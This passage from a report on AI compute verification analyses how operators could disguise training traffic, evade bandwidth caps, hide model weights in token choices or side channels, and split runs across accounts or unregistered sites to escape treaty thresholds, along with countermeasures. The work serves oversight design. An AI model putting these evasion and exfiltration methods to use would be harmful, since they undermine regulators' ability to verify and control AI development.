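Newer versions also don't require replicas to keep pace with each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), replicas train independently and send their changes to a central synchronizer, and the resulting models performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one run trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, with 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous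 training. Developers want these methods so they can more easily use chips in several places and survive hardware failures, so a verifier can't treat infrequent exchanges between replicas as a sign of concealment.

### Volume, timing and content

A verifier can look at how much data crosses a link, when it crosses, and what it contains. Each of the operator's methods affects these differently.

| Operator's method | Total volume | Timing pattern | Content |
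|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Rises | Bursts can disappear into a constant flow | Filler mixed with the real data |
| Delay | Unchanged | Bursts shift or spread out | Unchanged |
| Encryption | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Unreadable without the key |
| Less frequent exchanges | Falls by a factor of H or more | Bursts come less often | Combined changes to the weights instead of gradients |

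Padding only adds to the updates that replicas must send, so it can't bring a training run below a limit on total volume. It helps an operator only where the verifier already tolerates heavy traffic. For example, an operator could fill every link to a constant level while serving customers, then replace some of the filler with gradients. This costs little inside a data centre, where the operator has already paid for the links. But pods that only serve customers don't need constant heavy traffic between them, so the verifier could demand an explanation for it or prohibit it.

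Ordinary training tolerates only limited delay because every chip waits for the combined gradients. Streaming DiLoCo tolerates more: when Douillard and colleagues let updates arrive up to ten steps late, the loss rose by less than 0.2%. An operator could use this tolerance to spread a burst into a low, steady flow, which would defeat a detector that looks only for bursts but would not change the total volume.

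Encryption hides whether a large transfer contains gradients or a customer's video, but the verifier can still measure the transfer's size and timing. Cankaya points out that the operator usually holds the keys and can hand them over later for an audit. The operator can't do this if protected hardware keeps the keys from the operator too.

Taps on the internal links could capture gradients directly. Cankaya estimates that they would make up between 0.2% and 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, depending on where they are installed. The traffic is too heavy to record in full, so the taps would have to take random samples. They would also miss traffic carried by copper cables inside racks, because a simple splitter can copy light from an optical fibre but not a signal from a copper wire.

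No one appears to have published a test of padded or deliberately delayed training against a traffic detector. Rahman and Tajdari tested their multi-GPU disguises against a detector that read the chips' counters rather than traffic on the links between them. A verifier therefore has no detection rate or false-alarm rate for padding to compare with those for other sensors.

### What padding costs in web privacy

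Privacy researchers have measured the overhead of padding on Tor, a network that conceals which websites its users visit. An eavesdropper can often still guess the site from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic. Defences add dummy data or delay real data to make traffic from different sites look alike.

In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015), Juarez, Imani and colleagues filled gaps in web traffic with dummy data. This reduced one attack's accuracy at identifying websites from 91% to 20%, with less than 60% extra traffic and no added delay. A later defence, FRONT, increased traffic by 80% to 125% in tests reported in *State Machine Frameworks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2023). In *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014), sending data at a nearly constant rate increased traffic even more, by 180%, and roughly tripled the waiting time,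 but an attacker still identified the right site out of 120 in 23% of cases.

*Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), which used deep learning to undermine such defences, notes that total volume is hard to hide without a lot of extra traffic. It also cites a defence that increases traffic by 31% and delay by 34%.

These percentages apply to web traffic and are not estimates for AI clusters. Two web pages may differ in size by a factor of ten, but in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's comparison, training produced 100,000 times as much traffic as inference, so padding alone would have to increase the inference traffic by that factor to make it look like training. The web results are more relevant to low-communication training, whose traffic volume is much closer to that of inference. They also suggest that a verifier shouldn't judge a disguise by its success against one detector, since a better detector may be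 developed later.

### Capping the bandwidth between pods

A verifier could prevent chips from exchanging enough data to train together, instead of trying to recognise training traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions. One allows fast links within a fixed pod but severely limits communication with anything outside it. The other sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth.

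Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a physical switch that would set a pod's bandwidth to either about 1 megabit per second or the normal 400 gigabits per second. An inspector could see which setting was in use. The lower setting is meant to make large training runs take about 100 times as long.

Whether a cap achieves this depends on the training method. Suppose each pod holds one replica of the 70-billion-weight model and takes ten seconds to compute a step. The table gives the time to send the data divided by the time to compute the step, which is roughly how many times longer training would take.

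| Cap for each pod | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, H = 500 | DiLoCo, H = 500, four-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 28,000 | 56 | 14 |
| 1 megabit a second | 224,000 | 448 | 112 |

Both caps make ordinary training impractical, but only the lower one slows the lowest-traffic version of DiLoCo a hundredfold. The published four-bit tests used an H of 100, so it isn't certain that this version would learn as well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues more generally that low-communication training undermines the case for bandwidth limits.

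The lower cap could also interfere with permitted work. Cankaya's 256-GPU pod would need about 6 megabits a second even at two bytes per token, and 770 megabits a second in the usual format. A verifier would have to require compact answers, base the cap on the pod's declared work, or accept a smaller slowdown.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the closest thing to an adversarial test. Their ordinary training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB a second between the two servers, and they proposed a limit of 1 MB a second. Text, image and video generation stayed below that limit, although image generation reached about 700 KB a second. They then trained a model of 8 billion weights using DiLoCo with H = 500. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB a second, which set off their alarm.

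Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one simple form of DiLoCo on four GPUs. They did not test streaming, four-bit or asynchronous versions, or report detection and false-alarm rates. Each of their inference models fitted on one server, while commercial services often spread a model over many. Their monitor was software on the operator's own machines, and they describe it as trivially easy to fool. A cap built into sealed network equipment would be much harder to evade.

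Loading a model requires an exception to the bandwidth limit, since 140 GB would take 13 days at 1 megabit a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest restoring full bandwidth briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. A chip owner using DiLoCo could exchange updates in the same window, but at ten seconds a step the replicas would have trained separately for about 17,000 steps, far more than published tests support. The verifier could also restore full bandwidth only for incoming data. That is enough to load a model, but replicas in training also have to send updates out.

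A cap doesn't prevent training within a pod. At peak speed, 256 A100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, a quarter of the EU threshold. Cankaya notes that some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 chips, enough for an entire frontier run, so the size of the pod matters as much as the cap. A cap also leaves gaps for LoRA, which may exchange less than 1% as much data as full training, and for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method.

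### Recording everything at the boundary

A cap limits how much data crosses a link but doesn't reveal what the data is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a form that an auditor can check later. Oxford's AI governance initiative published the design in April 2026, but nobody has yet built the complete device.

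The device sits on every connection into or out of the cluster. It calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data. If the operator later changed even one character, the data would no longer match its hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's processor. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. (Each hash has to cover at least about ten tokens. Otherwise the verifier could hash every likely short phrase and look for matches.)

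An operator might try to hide a message in its packets, so the device removes most of the operator's control over how they are sent. It sets unused bytes to zero, replaces optional values in the packet headers with random ones, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both parties contribute to the random numbers and commit to their contributions in advance, so neither can choose the result.

The operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster that sends every token separately would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. More efficient formatting could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

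### Re-running a sample

To check the record, the verifier picks a hash, and the operator looks up the requests and answers behind it. For example, a hash of 150 packets with one token each might cover all 120 tokens of one answer and the first 30 of the next. The operator sends both requests and their answers to a secure facility, which runs the declared model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the recorded one.

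The facility has to reproduce the original calculation exactly, because even a small rounding difference can change a token. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, argues that this is possible for inference if the operator records details such as the chip type, the software version and the number of requests processed together. A commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. The draft's author suggests starting with inference.

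Cankaya and colleagues do not specify what share of the record to check. According to the working draft, if a fraction p of the recorded items is false, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident of catching at least one, the verifier needs about 3/p checks, which is 300 if 1% of the items are false or 3,000 if 0.1% are. The size of the data centre doesn't affect these numbers. In the draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 daily checks would cover about one request in 6 million.

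However, 0.1% may be too much to leave unchecked. The 100,000-GPU cluster sends out about 40 GB a second, and 0.1% of that could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in about seven hours. The verifier would need nearly 4 million checks, or about 10,000 a day, to have a 95% chance of catching an operator who smuggled out one such model over a year. If the answers used two bytes per token instead of 200, a stolen model would make up a larger share of the traffic, and about 100 checks a day would be enough.

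This system would defeat several disguises. An operator couldn't pass off gradients, weights or random filler as customers' answers, because re-running the requests would produce something else. Encrypting the data wouldn't help, because the operator has to supply the original. Rewriting the logs afterwards wouldn't help either. The operator also couldn't secretly serve customers with an undeclared model, because its answers wouldn't match the declared model's.

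### What could still get out

The checks cover only data that crosses the boundary. If an operator uses 30% of its chips for covert training and the rest for honest inference, every sampled answer will pass. Cankaya and colleagues say their device prevents the results of covert work from leaving but does not directly prevent the work. Detecting the work would require comparing the declared workload with what the chips could have done in the same time, which raises the problem of spare capacity again.

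The operator might also send the results out inside genuine answers. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a re-run that tolerates small rounding differences will sometimes accept more than one token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token by choosing among the accepted tokens. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that totals 40 megabits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. A LoRA correction a hundredth of that size would take about half an hour. Exact re-runs would remove most of this hidden capacity.

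*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring this leftover capacity. The verifier checks how well a permitted computation predicts each sampled output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for a hidden message. The two sides of a treaty can then agree on a maximum rate of unexplained data instead of trying to eliminate it.

Other channels carry much less. An operator could stop an answer early, blame a hardware fault, and use the stopping point as a signal. At normal failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send only about 1 kilobit a day this way.

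Signals could also bypass the recorded cables, for instance as radio waves or fluctuations on the power line. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the technical governance research group TGT, estimates that enclosures, jamming and inspections could limit these channels to a few kilobits a second for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years, but sending the outcome of an experiment would take less than a second. An operator could therefore still do covert research on monitored chips and use the results elsewhere.

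## Splitting a training run across accounts, providers and sites

Many AI rules apply only to training runs above a certain size, so an operator may escape them by splitting up a large run, even if every sensor works perfectly. Seferis and Fist (2026) call this compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

### How a size limit invites splitting

Suppose an operator runs 60,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. The chips perform about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold. The table shows two ways to divide the work into four jobs, each in a different account.

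| Arrangement | Operations per job | Chips per job | Operations per second, per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job for 100 days | 2 × 10^26 | 60,000 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Four jobs in a row, 25 days each | 5 × 10^25 | 60,000 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Four jobs at once, 100 days each | 5 × 10^25 | 15,000 | 6 × 10^18 |

The jobs can run one after another, with each loading the weights that the last one produced. They can also run at the same time, with each group of chips training its own copy of the model and exchanging updates with the other groups. This is practical over slow connections with methods that synchronise infrequently.

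Neither arrangement changes the operator's duties under a law like California's, which counts all the training that goes into a model. But no provider's records would show a job above 10^26 operations, so the regulator would again depend on the operator's own figure.

Limits on cluster size have the same weakness. As Heim and colleagues describe, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. An unreported cluster half that size could complete 10^26 operations in about two months.

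### Adding the parts back together

Seferis and Fist distinguish three forms of structuring. An operator can run the parts of a training run one after another, run them at the same time, or mask the work so that it doesn't look like training. They consider consecutive jobs the simplest and cheapest, because only the logistics change.

They propose that cloud providers look for all three, and they make five assumptions:

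- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's chips, running time, network bandwidth and outside traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They may report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Providers already collect most of these records for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing records.

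The detection method has four steps.

1. The provider asks what each job is for. If the customer declares training, the provider records it as training.
2. For every other job, the provider compares the total operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between machines with set limits. It labels the job "training" if all three figures reach their limits, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none does.
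3. For every period in a customer's history, the verifier adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another. It separately adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combines the two groups.
4. If any of these totals reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed reaches its own limit, the verifier refers the customer for inspection.

The limit on operations in the second step has to be far below the legal threshold, or the parts of a split run would fall under it and be left out of the sum. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26.

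They set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. They argue that the rest of the field would have moved on by then. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 10^18 operations a second, which is the output of roughly 2,700 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Every job in the example exceeds this limit by itself, so the verifier could flag all of them without linking the accounts. To stay below the limit, the operator would need at least 23 jobs running at once.

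Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting hard. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, an operator would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below it. Opening several accounts with one provider would help less, because a provider can fairly easily link jobs across its data centres. The argument is weaker for runs only slightly above the threshold, which two providers could share.

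### What the method would miss

Seferis and Fist reasoned through each form of structuring but ran no experiments, so their method has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. They conclude that the method would catch a run split into consecutive jobs, because splitting it this way doesn't reduce its speed. They also expect it to catch a run split into simultaneous jobs, unless the parts can train almost independently.

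They also expect masking to fail, because an operator can add fake activity but can't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that training needs. This argument is convincing for the number of chips and hours, which come from the bill, but less so for bandwidth, because low-communication training needs less of it.

Even when masking fails, the method may only label the job "potentially training", the same label it would give any customer using 2,700 H100s to serve a popular model. To avoid inspecting all of these customers, each provider has to recognise which jobs on its own chips are really training, and it will clear an operator who can disguise training as inference. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training this way. Their own detector caught as little as 6% of the training when the operator had designed the disguise to evade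 it.

The method could also flag honest customers who do train models, because it adds up every flagged job whether or not the jobs are related. A company that ran 100 separate experiments of 10^24 operations each would reach the 10^26 threshold without training a large model. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford training on this scale.

A verifier would link simultaneous jobs by how much data they exchange. Seferis and Fist propose estimating how much a frontier run normally exchanges and setting the limit a few orders of magnitude lower. For a model with 70 billion weights, one copy might send 140 gigabytes a step, or roughly 140,000 terabytes over a million steps. A limit 1,000 times lower would be 140 terabytes. Exchanging updates only every 500 steps would still send 280 terabytes, but also using four-bit numbers would cut the total to 70 terabytes,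 which is below the limit. To catch this, the verifier would need a lower limit, which more honest customers would exceed.

Seferis and Fist also expect detection because the exchanges would occur at regular intervals and because a training run normally has no reason to send data outside its data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) casts doubt on both reasons. It describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An operator could also stretch the exchanges over several training steps to make the pattern less distinct. Traffic between sites can be innocent. Developers have already trained frontier models such as GPT-4.5 across several data centres, partly because one site may not have enough electricity.

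Seferis and Fist name three trends that could defeat their method or make it less useful:

- Training could become possible with almost no communication, for instance if developers trained the specialised parts of a model separately and combined them at the end. If the parts could also be small, detection would be harder still, and the verifier might need chips that can attest to their own work.
- Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. At the rate they cite, a factor of three a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 4 × 10^24 in three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds.
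- People can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. This takes so little compute that no threshold on large runs would detect it.

### Pooling records across providers

If an operator splits a training run between providers, someone has to combine the providers' records to see the whole run. Kryś and colleagues note that a provider might see how much data a customer's chips exchange with outside addresses, but would struggle to interpret this without knowing what the chips at those addresses were doing.

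The providers would first need a shared way to identify customers. An operator could rent through several subsidiaries, so each provider would have to find out who ultimately owns or controls its customers. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the enhanced checks that banks make on high-risk customers. Providers would also have to measure compute the same way, keep records for as long as a run might last, and report the traffic between jobs.

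The records would have to include fairly small customers. A job of 10^24 operations takes 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% of peak speed, so the records would cover many companies that never come close to the legal threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a policy paper on export controls, also recommends monitoring use below the threshold. It adds that a foreign rival might rent chips for many small, permitted tasks to free its own chips for training. Adding up the rented jobs would not reveal that training, because it would run on the rival's own chips.

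Even if the pooled records contained no code or data, they would reveal a lot about honest customers. A sudden increase in rented chips could show that a company was preparing a new model, and traffic between two companies' jobs could expose an unannounced partnership. Some cloud providers also develop AI models, so sharing records directly would give them information about their competitors. Heim and colleagues warn of antitrust problems and conflicts with privacy law. They note that a European court struck down two earlier agreements on transferring personal data from the EU to the US.

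A central body could reduce these risks by receiving codes instead of customer names, as Seferis and Fist suggest. Every provider would have to use the same code for a given customer, or the records wouldn't match, and someone in the industry might still recognise a large customer from its pattern of use. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects customers well in ordinary cases but doesn't work for structuring, since no single provider has grounds for suspicion until someone adds up the parts. As a compromise, providers could send coded totals regularly and disclose details only if the combined total passed the threshold.

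The pool would also need to cover more than one country, or an operator could place parts of the training run with providers outside it. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering.

### Sites that no one has registered

Accounts with cloud companies leave bills, contracts and traffic records that a verifier can link. An operator with its own chips in unregistered buildings leaves none of these, and better detectors and pooled records don't help at a site the verifier doesn't know about.

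*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who trains across many such sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed a treaty to halt risky AI development. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require countries to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In the model, each hidden site stays within the 16-H100 limit and has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second.

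The developer has about two years. Rahman takes this limit from a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates measure the annual growth of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. When they are high, a run that starts later with better chips, better software and more money soon overtakes one that started earlier, which limits how long a run is worth continuing. At the rates Rahman gives for today's industry, the limit is about four and a half months. A treaty that slowed progress would raise it to 740 days and so give a cheater more time.

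The model then discounts the compute for the disadvantages of working this way:

useful compute = operations performed × η × χ

The factor η covers the losses from training on separated sites. The largest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned different things, because the average may perform worse than any of the copies. The factor χ covers the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of data. The memory at each site limits the model's size, and after a certain point more data improves a small model very little.

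The table shows the cheapest arrangement for several targets. The target allows for η but not χ, and the last column allows for both.

| Target, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed treaty ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
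| 3.8 × 10^25 (largest Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Small violations lose little efficiency, but the loss grows quickly as violations get larger. At 10^26 operations, η is 0.39 and χ is 0.21, so only about 8% of the operations count towards the model's quality. The 4,706 sites hold about 75,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days if they were in one building and ran at 40% of peak speed.

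The prices in the table also understate the cost of a good model. Matching a well-proportioned 10^25 run would take between 101 and 625 sites and cost at least $91 million. Rahman notes that χ penalizes a modest excess of data too heavily, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run. But the excess in the 101-site run is large, at 21 times the ideal ratio of data to model size.

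The results for a few sites are more reliable than those for thousands. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the treaty's limit. Rahman also assumes the developer has unlimited fresh training data, which is doubtful for the largest runs.

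Ansari cites Mueller's broader objection that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over all distributed computing. Rahman's estimates support this objection for training runs of about 10^24 operations, which need only two small sites, but much less for frontier models, which would still need thousands of sites and billions of dollars.

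### Counting memory as well as speed

The proposed treaty already counted chips as one cluster if an operator networked them to work together. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that banning hidden networks doesn't make the ban enforceable. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

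A recent US export rule has a similar clause. It restricts supplying chips to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the limit corresponds to a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Linked sites are those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It isn't obvious that sites exchanging a model update every half hour would qualify. The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which should make it harder to divide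 the work among subsidiaries.

MIRI has since added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster. The original definition limited only computing speed, so an operator could stay under the limit while using older chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of high-speed memory instead of 1,280. The extra memory lets each site train a larger model, which reduces the loss from χ. Under the new definition, countries must register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory.

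Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. Matching the same quality would take about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 run would cost about 50% more. (MIRI's earlier summary put the increase at nearly double.)

However, the two-site and 4,706-site arrangements in the table already use 16 H100s per site, so each site has exactly the permitted 1,280 gigabytes. The new limit wouldn't affect either arrangement, and the two-site one is the cheapest way to break the treaty's main rule. A lower limit would make that harder but would bring inspections closer to covering ordinary users, since a standard eight-GPU server already has 640 gigabytes.

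### Finding hidden sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies or other private groups and against governments.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
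| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are Rahman's judgements, not test results. Traffic monitoring works poorly because each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is less than the average US home connection provides, and an operator can vary the timing of the traffic without slowing the training. Limiting bandwidth to 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a verifier can't single out sites it doesn't know about, so it would have to slow everyone's internet connection.

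Splitting a training run makes it less efficient, so it requires more chips, which makes a chip registry much more effective. Owners would report every purchase, transfer and disposal to the registry. Timed messages between chips and trusted servers could also show roughly where the chips are. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. However, many existing chips lack the necessary firmware, and newer training methods can combine different types of chip, so an operator could add old, unregistered chips to a run.

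Whistleblowing becomes more likely as the operation grows. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. Over two years, the chance that at least one person reports it would be about 18% if ten people knew and about 87% if 100 did. A training run split across thousands of sites would need many people to install and repair the machines. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Such rewards would help less against a government, which can threaten its own staff and keep foreign investigators away.

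Forensic accountants could also expose a large operation by comparing a company's spending on chips, buildings and electricity with what it has declared. In a market economy, $441 million of unexplained hardware would be hard to hide, but $1.6 million might pass as an ordinary purchase.

Inspectors who find one site may discover evidence there that leads to others. Rahman warns that inspectors should coordinate their visits, because some training methods continue when individual sites drop out, and raiding one site would alert the operator without stopping the run.

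The treaty's effectiveness against a government depends heavily on how completely its members count existing chips at the start. If they registered 10 million chips and missed another 100,000 (1%), the missed chips would more than fill all 4,706 sites.
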